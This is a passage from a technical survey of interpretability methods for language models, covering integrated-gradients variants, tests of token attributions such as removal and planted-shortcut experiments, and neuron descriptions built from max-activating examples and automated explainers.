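Suppose the current point is (4, 4), the baseline is (0, 0) and the anchor is (3, 5). The anchor's first coordinate is between 0 and 4, so it stays at 3. Its second is outside that range, so with steps of one tenth it is replaced by 3.6, which is one tenth of the way from 4 to 0. The next point is therefore (3, 3.6). Sanyal and Ren offer two rules for choosing the anchor. One picks the neighbour that needs the smallest total adjustment, and the other picks the neighbour with the most coordinates that can stay unchanged.

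If $z_0,\dots,z_m$ are the resulting points, ordered from the baseline to the word, the score of coordinate $i$ is approximately

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}(z_{k,i}-z_{k-1,i})\,\frac{\partial F(z_k)}{\partial z_i}.$$

A continuous path through these points would still satisfy completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, but not symmetry between coordinates, because they no longer move in proportion. Two copies of the same word are still treated symmetrically because they follow the same path. The method depends on the choice of axes, since step 3 checks coordinates one at a time. Rotating the embedding space would change the path and could change a token's total score, neither of which happens with a straight line.

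The jumps between points can be large, which makes the sum less accurate. Adding steps doesn't necessarily help, because it also changes the route. One can instead insert extra points between neighbouring ones, but those are again mixtures of words. Sanyal and Ren reported better results than with ordinary integrated gradients in ablation tests on several sentiment datasets and in a human evaluation.

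### Moving one word at a time

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Joseph Enguehard, 2023) keeps the straight line but moves only one word at a time. To score each word, the method replaces it with the mask token, then moves from the mask to the word while the rest of the sentence stays fixed. Each intermediate point therefore has only one unnatural embedding.

The formula simplifies if one adds up the coordinates of each token. Let $x_{\setminus i}$ be the sentence with token $i$ masked. Only token $i$ changes along its path, so by completeness

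$$\text{SIG}_i(x)=F(x)-F(x_{\setminus i}).$$

In sequential integrated gradients, a token's total score is the drop in the output when that token is masked, which is also its ablation score. For a seven-word sentence with 50 steps per word, the method needs 350 gradient computations to approximate these scores, while ablation computes them exactly in eight forward passes. The integral is needed only to divide a token's score among the coordinates of its embedding.

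The same reasoning applies to Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues' formula interpolates the embedding of a single token. If the other tokens stay fixed, that token's exact total score depends only on the two ends of the path, which both occur in training, and not on the half-masked points between them.

Moving one word at a time gives up completeness for the sentence as a whole. Take an invented classifier whose logit for "positive" is 1 on "not bad", −0.5 with only "not", −2 with only "bad" and 0 with neither. If $a$ and $b$ show how far "not" and "bad" are present, a function with these values is

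$$F(a,b)=-0.5a-2b+3.5ab.$$

| Method | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The methods even give "bad" scores of opposite sign. Its sequential score is positive because removing "bad" from the full phrase lowers the logit. Its integrated gradients score is negative because that method also includes the early part of the path, where "not" is still too weak to reverse the meaning and "bad" lowers the logit.

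Sequential scores can also miss redundant words. If either of two words is enough to make a review positive, masking only one of them changes nothing, so both score zero. Integrated gradients can divide the credit between them. For the function $a+b-ab$, with both features going from 0 to 1, integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each feature.

Enguehard tested the sequential method with BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on sentiment datasets, and reported that it did better than both ordinary and discretized integrated gradients in most ablation tests. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the method's scores come from ablating single tokens, which gives it an advantage in such tests.

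### Saturated stretches of the path

Integrated gradients was meant to avoid saturation by including the part of the path where the output rises. But it also includes the flat part, which can strongly affect the scores. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured this effect in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020), using three image classifiers that predate the widespread use of transformers in vision.

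For each image, they found the first point at which the output had completed 90 percent of its rise, and split the integral there. By completeness, the first part's scores add up to 90 percent of the total change and the second part's to 10 percent. The second part can still change individual scores a lot, because large positive and negative scores can cancel in the sum. If two pixels score 0.5 and 0.4 in the first part and 2 and −1.9 in the second, the second part adds only 0.1 to the sum but largely determines the final scores of 2.5 and −1.5.

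Miglani and colleagues found that, across 2,500 images, the flat part of the path contributed more to the scores than the part where the output rises. In Inception-v3, the output completed 90 percent of its rise after 28 percent of the path on average, yet the vector of scores from the rest of the path was about 2.5 times as long as the vector from the rising part. The ratio was about 1.8 for ResNet-50 and 1.7 for VGG-19. The final scores were also more similar to those from the flat part, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 in Inception-v3, compared with 0.63 for the rising part.

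Their remedy, Split IG, keeps only the scores from the first part. These scores add up to 90 percent of the change, so Split IG does not satisfy completeness exactly. In an ablation test on Inception-v3, where a larger value means a better ranking of pixels, Split IG reached 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the whole path and 0.16 for the flat part alone. Its scores also changed less when the researchers added a little noise to the image. The same ordering held for the other two networks.

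These experiments used logits as the target. If the target is a probability instead, the softmax reduces the influence of stretches of the path where the probability is flat and close to 1, but it has little such effect where the probability levels off at 0.5, for example.

The finding may not carry over to text. For many of the texts that Makino and colleagues ran through BERT and RoBERTa, the gradient was close to zero on most of the path, so a long flat stretch would add little to the attributions. In the LLaMA example, the distortion came from the start of the path, which Split IG would keep. A text's output can also rise past 90 percent of the total change and then fall again, which makes the first crossing a poor place to split. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the path, which can reveal any of these problems.

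## How well the token scores hold up in tests

Attribution methods can disagree sharply about the same word. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four methods applied to a BERT model that classifies sentences from film reviews. In one sentence, the word "eastwood" scored highest by the length of its gradient, lowest by gradient times input and by LIME, and in between by integrated gradients. (LIME hides random subsets of the words, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear model whose weights serve as scores.) Someone who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names couldn't tell from these scores whether it did.

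There is no ground truth to settle the disagreement, because no parameter in a network records how much a word mattered, and the words people would highlight may not be the ones the model used. "Importance" also has several meanings, such as a word's share of the output or the effect of removing it, and these can differ. Earlier evaluations used human judgement, gradients, internal representations or changes in predicted probability in place of ground truth, and Bastings and colleagues note that these led to conflicting recommendations.

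### Removing the highest-scoring tokens

The most common test removes tokens and measures how the output changes. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the model's original prediction on the text $x$, and let $R$ be the set of highest-scoring tokens. Two standard measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\text{ without }R),$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(R\text{ alone}).$$

If $R$ contains the tokens that matter, comprehensiveness should be high because the prediction depends on them, and sufficiency should be close to zero because those tokens support the prediction on their own.

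Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree. The invented classifier's logit for "positive" was 1 on "not bad", −0.5 on "not" and −2 on "bad", and integrated gradients ranks "not" first. Removing "not" lowers the logit by 3, so the ranking does well on comprehensiveness, but keeping only "not" lowers it by 1.5, so the ranking does badly on sufficiency. The opposite happens when either of two words is enough for the prediction, because keeping one of them preserves the whole output but removing it changes nothing.

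Both measures use only the order of the scores. Integrated gradients and its sequential version differed greatly in the scores they gave "not" and "bad", but both ranked "not" first, so they get identical results. A removal test therefore can't measure whether scores are the right size, and a method does no better on it for satisfying completeness.

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) avoided choosing a fixed number of tokens to mask. They masked from 0 to 100 percent of the tokens in steps of 10 percentage points, in order of score, and measured the area under the curve of the model's performance. They ran this test on BERT and two older kinds of network, using film reviews, tweets, and pairs of sentences that might contradict each other. They tested the plain gradient and gradient times input, but not integrated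 gradients.

Gradient-based methods did best. Ablating one token at a time did considerably worse, which is surprising because the test itself removes tokens. A likely reason is that ablation gives redundant words scores of zero, so they stay in the text until late in the test and the model keeps performing well. Sequential integrated gradients produces token totals equal to ablation scores, so it may have less of a built-in advantage in such tests than one would expect.

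The broadest removal test here for decoders, by Liu and colleagues, covered six models and two tasks, with 1,000 passages per task. The table compares integrated gradients with the length of the plain gradient on the story passages. Higher values mean that the log-probability of the correct word fell further.

| Model | IG, tokens set to zero | Gradient length, tokens set to zero | IG, tokens set to padding | Gradient length, tokens set to padding |
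|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.68 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.80 | 1.73 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69 | 1.64 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50 | 1.78 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The plain gradient did better on both LLaMA models and integrated gradients did slightly better on both Qwen models, whichever replacement was used. The pattern was the same on the translation task. The lead on Qwen doesn't seem to come from averaging along the path, because gradient times input came within 0.01 of integrated gradients in all eight Qwen comparisons. Gradient times input also took a twentieth of the computation.

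For Gemma-3 1B, the plain gradient was far ahead when zeros replaced the removed tokens, but the two methods were level when padding did. With padding, removing random tokens already scored 0.63 and no method scored above 0.81, so the test could hardly distinguish the methods.

Two new methods usually scored highest, and neither depends on which word is being explained. Temperature Scope measures how strongly each token affects the length of the model's final vector, which controls how confident the prediction is. Fisher Scope measures each token's effect along the direction in which the whole distribution over next words is most sensitive. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, one of the two beat the best older method by a statistically significant margin.

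Liu and colleagues conclude that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on. But the result suggests that removal tests reward methods for finding tokens whose loss disrupts the prediction in general. A method that never uses the target word can score best on this test even though it can't explain why a model preferred "Dublin" to "Belfast".

### Are the altered texts too strange?

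A passage with a fifth of its tokens replaced by zeros is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the input is strange rather than because information is missing. This is one reason Sundararajan and colleagues preferred axioms to tests. The sufficiency test has a similar problem. Atanasova and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which models stayed confident after losing most of their input, even when the few remaining words made no sense to people. A set of words can therefore pass the sufficiency test without being what the model relied on in the full text.

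One way to test this objection is to remove the same number of tokens at random. If strangeness alone explained the fall, random removal would cause as large a fall. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with zeros, random removal scored between 0.18 and 0.42, and integrated gradients scored between 0.61 and 1.71. Most of the effect therefore depends on which tokens are missing. This control is less useful for choosing between two good methods, because one may score higher simply by picking tokens whose absence is more disruptive.

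Repeating the test with a different replacement shows whether the results depend on that choice. The LLaMA and Qwen results hold with both zeros and padding, so they deserve more trust than the Gemma results.

Retraining the model addresses this problem but takes more computation. Remove and Retrain, which Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed for images in 2019, removes the highest-scoring features from the whole dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. The new model is familiar with the altered inputs because it was trained on them, but it isn't the model the scores were computed for. If two words in a review both reveal its label and the first model used only one of them, the new model can learn to use the other, and its accuracy won't fall even though the scores were right.

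### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues avoid removing anything by training a model whose reasons they know. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Copy some texts from a dataset, insert invented tokens such as "#0" and "#1", and let these tokens determine the label. The copies make the dataset 20 percent larger.
2. Train a model on the mixed data.
3. Check that the model is almost always right on new texts where only the invented tokens reveal the label, and that a model trained on the original data does no better than chance on them.
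4. Compute token scores and see whether the invented tokens come out on top.

BERT passed the check in step 3 with at least 99.7 percent accuracy, while models trained on the original data got 50 percent. The researchers used three kinds of shortcut. In the first and simplest, a single token determines the label. In the second, that token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, "#0" and "#1" both appear and their order determines the label. For the last two, the researchers also put one of the tokens into ordinary texts without changing the label, so that its presence alone would not mark a text as artificial.

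Precision is the share of a shortcut's $k$ tokens that appear among the $k$ highest-scoring tokens. The table gives the precision for BERT on sentences from reviews, which average 20 tokens, and on full reviews, which are about ten times as long. The last column covers all nine combinations of shortcut and dataset, including those that use a dataset of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

| Method | Sentences, single token | Sentences, ordered pair | Full reviews, single token | Full reviews, ordered pair | Range over all nine |
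|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.87–1.00 |
| LIME, best version | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.59–1.00 |
| IG, mask baseline, logit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.47–0.99 |
| IG, mask baseline, probability | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.28–0.80 |
| IG, padding baseline, logit | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14–0.79 |
| IG, padding baseline, probability | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.10–0.81 |
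| IG, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.29–0.59 |

The results for integrated gradients depended heavily on the settings. With the mask baseline, attributing the logit worked better than attributing the probability in all nine cases. With the padding baseline, the method found a single token in a short sentence fairly well but failed on most other tasks. Even the best version was clearly worse than scoring tokens by the length of a single gradient.

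With a zero baseline, integrated gradients had exactly the same precision as gradient times input, whether it used 100 steps or 1,000. BERT's normalisation could explain this. If the path starts from zero before the normalisation, extra steps only add rescaled copies of the gradient at the input, so the order of the scores doesn't change.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to integrated gradients, because the gradient method that scored highest used the length of each token's vector, while every version of integrated gradients used signed sums. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the plain gradient's coordinates instead of taking its length, its precision fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. Integrated gradients may therefore have scored lower because of how its 768 scores per token were combined into one number, rather than because of the integration path.

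Signed scores are especially risky for shortcuts made of two tokens. In "not bad", the word "bad" helps make the phrase positive, but its integrated gradient is negative. In a longer text, a ranking by signed score could put "bad" below words that have no effect.

The results changed again for an LSTM, where integrated gradients with an "unknown word" token as its baseline had a precision between 0.71 and 1.00 and matched or beat the gradient's length in all nine cases. The precision of the gradient's length dropped to about 0.5 on every shortcut with two tokens, which usually means it found one token and missed the other. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy.

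LIME on BERT mostly did better when it replaced words with the "unknown word" token instead of the mask token. The researchers think this is because fine-tuning includes unknown words but no masks. If so, the "unknown word" token might also be a better baseline than the mask for integrated gradients on a fine-tuned BERT, but the researchers report that baseline only for the LSTM.

All these figures come from one training run per model, and an invented token that fully determines the label is a much clearer signal than most words. But real shortcuts of this kind exist. Bastings and colleagues cite BERT classifiers that largely ignored a review's text when it contained a rating such as "7 / 10".

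### Randomising the weights

A map of scores that reflects what a model has learned should change when random numbers replace the trained weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Julius Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) made this check well known through a study of image classifiers. Some of its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using the classifier.

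Integrated gradients can partly fail this check because its formula multiplies the averaged gradient by $x_i-x'_i$. If random weights give two tokens gradients of about the same size, but one token's embedding is four times as far from the baseline, that token's score vector will tend to be about four times as long, whatever the weights are. The maps from the trained and randomised models can look alike for this reason even if training strongly affected the scores. Randomising the embedding table as well removes this source of similarity.

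Atanasova and colleagues tested whether explanations are similar when models have similar internal activations, as they should be if the explanation method is good. For each kind of network, they trained five copies from different random starting points and left five more untrained, with random weights. They then compared pairs of these models on each text and calculated the rank correlation between the difference in activations and the difference in explanations. No method was best in every case, though LIME and the gradient-based methods often did well.

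They also compared the scores with words people had highlighted as reasons for the label. When they averaged the gradient-based scores across each token's coordinates, the scores for trained models agreed with the highlights about as poorly as those for untrained models, and sometimes worse. Disagreement with people doesn't prove that a method is unfaithful, but its scores should distinguish a trained BERT from an untrained one. This evidence is indirect for integrated gradients, since it comes from simpler methods such as gradient times input.

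### Can anyone use the scores?

Another test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do, a property known as simulatability. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal asked participants to predict a model's outputs, first without explanations and then with them. A useful explanation should make the second set of predictions more accurate. Attribution methods have mostly had disappointing results in tests of this kind. Danish Pruthi and colleagues later replaced the participants with a second model, gave it the token scores during training, and measured how much its performance improved.

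Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, applied this idea to translation into English. They took attribution maps from two existing translation models, Marian-MT and the larger mBART, and inserted them into the attention of a smaller "student" model trained from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs. They tried four ways of combining the maps with the student's own attention, and multiplication usually worked best. The table gives the student's BLEU score for multiplication in the encoder, the part of the model that reads the source sentence. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

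| Source of the maps | No map | IG | Gradient length | Attention weights | Value Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marian-MT, German | 25.8 | 35.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| Marian-MT, French | 27.0 | 40.1 | 37.9 | 55.8 | 54.1 |
| Marian-MT, Arabic | 40.7 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| mBART, German | 26.1 | 28.8 | 28.4 | 39.0 | 51.4 |
| mBART, French | 27.1 | 37.5 | 38.0 | 59.7 | 63.0 |
| mBART, Arabic | 40.7 | 53.5 | 54.5 | 73.4 | 74.4 |

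Value Zeroing, a form of ablation inside the attention mechanism, blocks what one token passes to the others and measures how much their vectors change. Integrated gradients helped the student in every row, but it ranked between fourth and seventh of eight methods.

The scores above 70 are not ordinary translation results, because the student receives the maps at test time too, and the maps contain hints about the correct translation they explain. The experiment measures how much of this information a map provides in a form that attention can use, and attention weights already have that form. A further result is consistent with this. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to reproduce the maps, and the maps whose top three tokens it reproduced most accurately also tended to help the student most.

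Inserting the maps elsewhere changed the ranking. Cross-attention seems the natural place for a map between source and translation, because it connects each word of the translation with the source sentence. There, integrated gradients raised the French score from 27.0 to 31.7, the largest gain of any method, while attention weights lowered it to 19.9. But integrated gradients lowered the Arabic score from 40.7 to 29.6. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the maps disrupt the student's output once its translation departs from the reference. The better results in the encoder are harder to interpret, because attention there connects source words only with one another.

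Some critics think the field has problems beyond the choice of test. Researchers often call a method successful because its highlights look sensible, or because it does well on a measure that has little to do with fixing a model. An attribution map also describes only an input that someone has already run. Researchers could instead group test examples by what the model did and look for what the examples in each group have in common, but papers rarely compare attribution with this simple alternative.

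These critics have also tested image classifiers with planted shortcuts. They hid trigger patches in images and compared the maps from 16 methods in the Captum library with the patches' true positions. All but one method almost always scored worse than a blank map. The measure penalised any highlighting outside the patch, so a map could score worse than the blank one and still show a person where the patch was. But beating the blank map was easy, since a map that highlighted one correct pixel and nothing else would have done so.

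The criticism is fair for a single map, which gives little information about how a model behaves on other inputs. Token scores can still save time when examples are long and share many words, because they help people choose which words to check first. They also helped Daniel Ziegler and colleagues find inputs that fooled a language classifier in 2022, though the work took a great deal of human effort and was hard to scale.

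### Where the tests agree

The most consistent finding is that reducing a token's scores to one number works better with their vector length than with their average. Atanasova and colleagues compared the two for gradient times input on BERT, using a combined measure of five properties that runs from 0 to 1. Lengths scored 0.80 on sentence pairs, 0.68 on film reviews and 0.75 on tweets, while averages scored 0.36, 0.43 and 0.31. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also found that lengths always worked better than averages in their translation experiments.

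Averaging a token's 768 coordinates ranks tokens exactly as summing them does, because the average is the sum divided by 768. With integrated gradients, the sum preserves completeness and the sign of a token's effect, but the vector's length seems better at finding the tokens that matter. It makes sense to compute both, using the length to find the important tokens and the sum to see whether each one raised or lowered the output. A token with a large length but a sum near zero is worth checking with more steps or by ablation.

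The tests also give little evidence that averaging gradients over a path helps much. Integrated gradients did worse than the plain gradient on BERT and LLaMA, matched gradient times input on Qwen, and was within about two BLEU points of the plain gradient when the maps went into the translation model's encoder. Most of these comparisons used only one or two baselines, so a better baseline might change the result.

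The best method depends on the model and the test. The length of the plain gradient was excellent for finding shortcuts in BERT but poor for finding them in an LSTM, and attention weights helped a translation model in one place and harmed it in another. The largest model in these experiments has 4 billion parameters, so the rankings may not hold for much larger ones. Anyone who can fine-tune their own model can use Bastings and colleagues' procedure to choose a method. They can plant the kind of shortcut they are worried about, see which method finds it, and then use that method on the real data.

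## Describing neurons by the examples that activate them most

Token scores describe one output at a time. Max-activating examples show what a neuron responds to across many texts.

### Collecting the passages

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a large collection of text and cut it into passages.
2. Run the model on every passage and record the neuron's activation at every token.
3. Rank the passages by the highest activation of any token in them, and keep the top ones.
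4. Read these passages with the most strongly activating tokens highlighted, and describe the pattern.

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using the passages that activate each one most. The top passages for one neuron include a request for Python code for a reinforcement learning algorithm, advice on settings for Q-learning, and a summary of research on learning to steer a vehicle. The obvious description is "terms related to reinforcement learning".

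The method needs no baseline, gradient or target output, so it avoids the choices that strongly affected the results of integrated gradients. One forward pass gives the activations of every neuron, so a single run through the collection is enough to study all of them. Each description draws on many texts, and people can reuse it when the neuron appears in another analysis. Choi and colleagues built a tool for searching the neurons by description and report that it helped users find misleading associations behind some of the model's known failures.

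Negative activations matter in some models. In BERT, GELU keeps activations from falling far below zero, so the high values are the interesting ones. In Llama, each activation is a product:

$$n_i=\text{SiLU}(a_i\cdot z)\,(b_i\cdot z).$$

Here $z$ is the vector that enters the MLP, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are learned vectors, and SiLU is a smooth function much like GELU. The second factor can be negative. If the factors are 3 and −2, the activation is −6, and the neuron subtracts six times its value vector from the residual stream.

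Choi and colleagues therefore keep separate lists of the passages that activate a neuron most positively and most negatively. For one neuron, the negative list includes passages about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, while the positive list includes passages about east coast beers and ski routes in the Eastern Sierra. They label this a "West/East coast" neuron. But the Eastern Sierra is in California, so the positive side may respond to "east" in general.

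The collection of text limits what anyone can find, since a neuron that responds to programming errors may look meaningless if the collection contains only novels. Choi and colleagues combined a million chatbot conversations with web text totalling 10 billion tokens, because their model had learned from web text and was then adapted for chat. They also put the standard opening of a Llama chat before each web passage, so that the model would process it as a user's message. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *ADAG* that neurons in later layers often depend on distant tokens, so passages shouldn't be too short.

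Researchers usually look at ten to twenty passages per neuron. With only a few, a shared theme can easily be a coincidence, while a longer list starts to include weaker activations that may have other causes. Even twenty passages show very little of what a neuron does, since they are only the top 0.04 percent of a collection of 50,000.

### The interpretability illusion

A clear pattern in the top passages can disappear when one changes the collection. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most activated one neuron, number 221 in the last layer of BERT-base. They found a different pattern in each of these collections:

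| Collection | What the top sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages used for question answering | They describe historical events and begin with a date |
| Novels | A character takes an object out of something |

To find out how common this was, they used 624,712 sentences from these three collections and a random sample of Wikipedia. For each sentence, they recorded BERT's final 768-coordinate vector at the classification marker. They treated each coordinate as a neuron and collected its top ten sentences from each collection. They did the same for random directions, ranking sentences by the dot product of their vectors with a random vector.

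Two annotators then judged whether each set of ten sentences had a pattern. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether a set contained top sentences or a random selection.

| Set of ten sentences | Number annotated | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
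| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns in the top sentences were also stronger, covering an average of about 6.8 of the ten sentences, compared with 5.1 in the random sets that had a pattern. But the patterns depended on the collection, and the researchers counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections. The counts for the separate collections add up to only 25, so it is unclear how many neurons they annotated in all four.

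The most worrying result is that random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. A random direction mixes all 768 coordinates, and there is no reason for it to represent a single concept.

These "neurons" are coordinates of a vector that, unlike an MLP's hidden activations, has not just passed through a nonlinearity acting on each coordinate separately. There is therefore little reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random directions, and the experiment can't show whether MLP neurons have stable meanings. But ten top sentences can suggest a convincing meaning where none may exist, and someone reading top passages for an MLP neuron could make the same mistake.

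Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. The first is that each collection covers only a narrow part of the language. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy from its BERT vector alone. The top sentences from Quora and from the novels therefore come from different regions of the vector space, even when they activate the same neuron equally strongly.

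The second explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences furthest along any direction may therefore come from one small cluster and share a topic, even if the direction as a whole has nothing to do with that topic. To test this, the researchers compared the similarities among the top sentences with those between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours in the collection. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two sets of similarities averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically clear, but both overlaps are small, so the conclusion that the patterns come mainly from local clusters seems too strong.

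A few unusual sentences also appeared in many neurons' top-ten lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most unusual 1 percent of Quora sentences filled 48 percent of all top-ten places. The illusion remained even when the researchers left out the most unusual 10 percent.

The third explanation is that people see patterns too readily. One annotator recorded 0.56 patterns per set on average, another 1.6.

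Some directions did have a consistent meaning. The researchers divided the sentences in each collection into five equal groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then counted how often common words appeared in each group. In a single collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across all five groups for between 23 and 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent did so in all four collections, still far more than expected by chance. This method uses the whole range of activations, so it can find a trend that the top ten sentences don't show.

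### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron can also be *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so some concepts have to share neurons. Choi and colleagues mention superposition as a possible reason why neurons that seem to be about the Bible are sometimes active on unrelated texts.

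Suppose a neuron's activation is between 6 and 9 on baseball reports and between 3 and 5 on legal contracts. If the collection has at least twenty baseball reports, the top twenty passages will all be about baseball. In a collection of legal documents, the same neuron would seem to respond to contracts. Both descriptions are correct but incomplete. Bolukbasi and colleagues' random directions, by contrast, may have no fixed set of meanings.

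Arora and colleagues note that researchers have largely turned from neurons to learned features, which they hope are easier to interpret, but argue that some neurons are interpretable. The practical problem with max-activating examples is that a neuron's top passages don't show whether it has a second meaning that appears further down the list.

### Letting language models write the descriptions

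Reading passages by hand is too slow for a whole model. The expert in Choi and colleagues' study took about 3.6 minutes to describe either the positive or the negative activations of one neuron. At that rate, describing only the positive activations of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 27,500 hours.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe neurons. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the method in the course notes *Automated Interpretability*. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. An "explainer" model used passages and the neuron's activations on them to write a short description of the neuron. A "simulator" model then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a text.

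The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 10 and 0. A simulator that predicts exactly these values scores 1. If the description is too broad and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10 and 10, the score falls to 0.58. Predictions of 0, 0, 5 and 0 also score 1, because correlation ignores scale.

Random passages are a poor test of a neuron's description because most neurons rarely fire, so Bills and colleagues also reported scores on a mixture of top and random passages. OpenAI announced that over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. Choi and colleagues give the average score as 0.151. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models, and OpenAI called most of the well-explained neurons "not very interesting".

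Bills and colleagues also proposed an ablation score, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measures the effect on the model's output:

$$1-\frac{\text{change in output with predicted activations}}{\text{change in output with the neuron's mean activation}}.$$

Each change is the average distance between the model's original and altered next-token probabilities. The score is 1 if substituting the predicted activations leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if it does no better than substituting the neuron's mean. Because this score takes much more computation, the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

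Choi and colleagues made the process better and cheaper. They highlighted the strongly activating tokens instead of listing a number after each one, which made passages easier for the explainer to read. They also generated 25 descriptions per neuron, scored them using an 8-billion-parameter simulator they had trained for the task, and kept the one with the highest score. The process cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, or $21,000 for the whole model.

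Generating several descriptions helps because the first plausible one can be wrong. For example, one neuron's top passages include an English notice in capital letters, a Russian message about datasets and an Italian sentence about black holes. The description "mentions of stability, reliability, or questions about the quality of something" scored 0.08, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and their Russian equivalent scored 0.86. Most of the gain came from the first few descriptions, and the average best score followed a power law in the number of descriptions.

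On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and those of the human expert, one of the researchers, scored 0.55. The expert could revise descriptions after seeing their scores but tried only about three per neuron, so having fewer attempts may explain some of the difference. The trained simulator could also have worked better with descriptions in the style it had learned from. With an ordinary language model as the simulator, the automated descriptions still scored slightly higher, averaging 0.38 compared with the expert's 0.34.

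### Do the descriptions hold up?

A description can score highly and still contain large errors. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The scoring used five top passages and five random ones. If "2001" appears in 0.1 percent of passages, at least one of the five random passages will contain it only about 0.5 percent of the time. The description would therefore nearly always get a perfect score, although half of it is wrong.

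They therefore tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit and put each one into a sentence. The researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them, counting any activation above zero as firing. They also searched a large collection of text for passages on which the neuron did fire, and had GPT-3.5 check whether those passages fit the description.

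On average, a neuron fired on 64 percent of the words that fit its description, and only 50 percent of the text it fired on matched that description. A neuron described as responding to "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The original scores did not predict which descriptions were accurate. Among these neurons, the correlation between score and accuracy was −0.1.

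The second figure looks worse under the strict definition of firing, which counts even a barely positive activation. A higher threshold would exclude these weak activations, but the neuron would then also fire on fewer of the words that fit the description. The descriptions came from the top passages, so it isn't surprising that they miss weaker activations. The low figures matter most if someone takes "days of the week" to mean that the neuron fires on all days of the week and nothing else.

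The descriptions can also be ambiguous. More than 30 percent contain the phrase "related to". For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves unclear whether the neuron should fire on "pasta", "cheese" or both. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for explanations.

SASC, another method in Atkinson and Feucht's notes, also tests descriptions on new text. A language model writes texts that match the description, and the score is how much more they activate the neuron than unrelated texts do. On artificial test cases with known answers, SASC recovered the right description 88 percent of the time. Atkinson and Feucht warn that the search for top phrases used text from the same dataset as the answers, which may have made the task easier.

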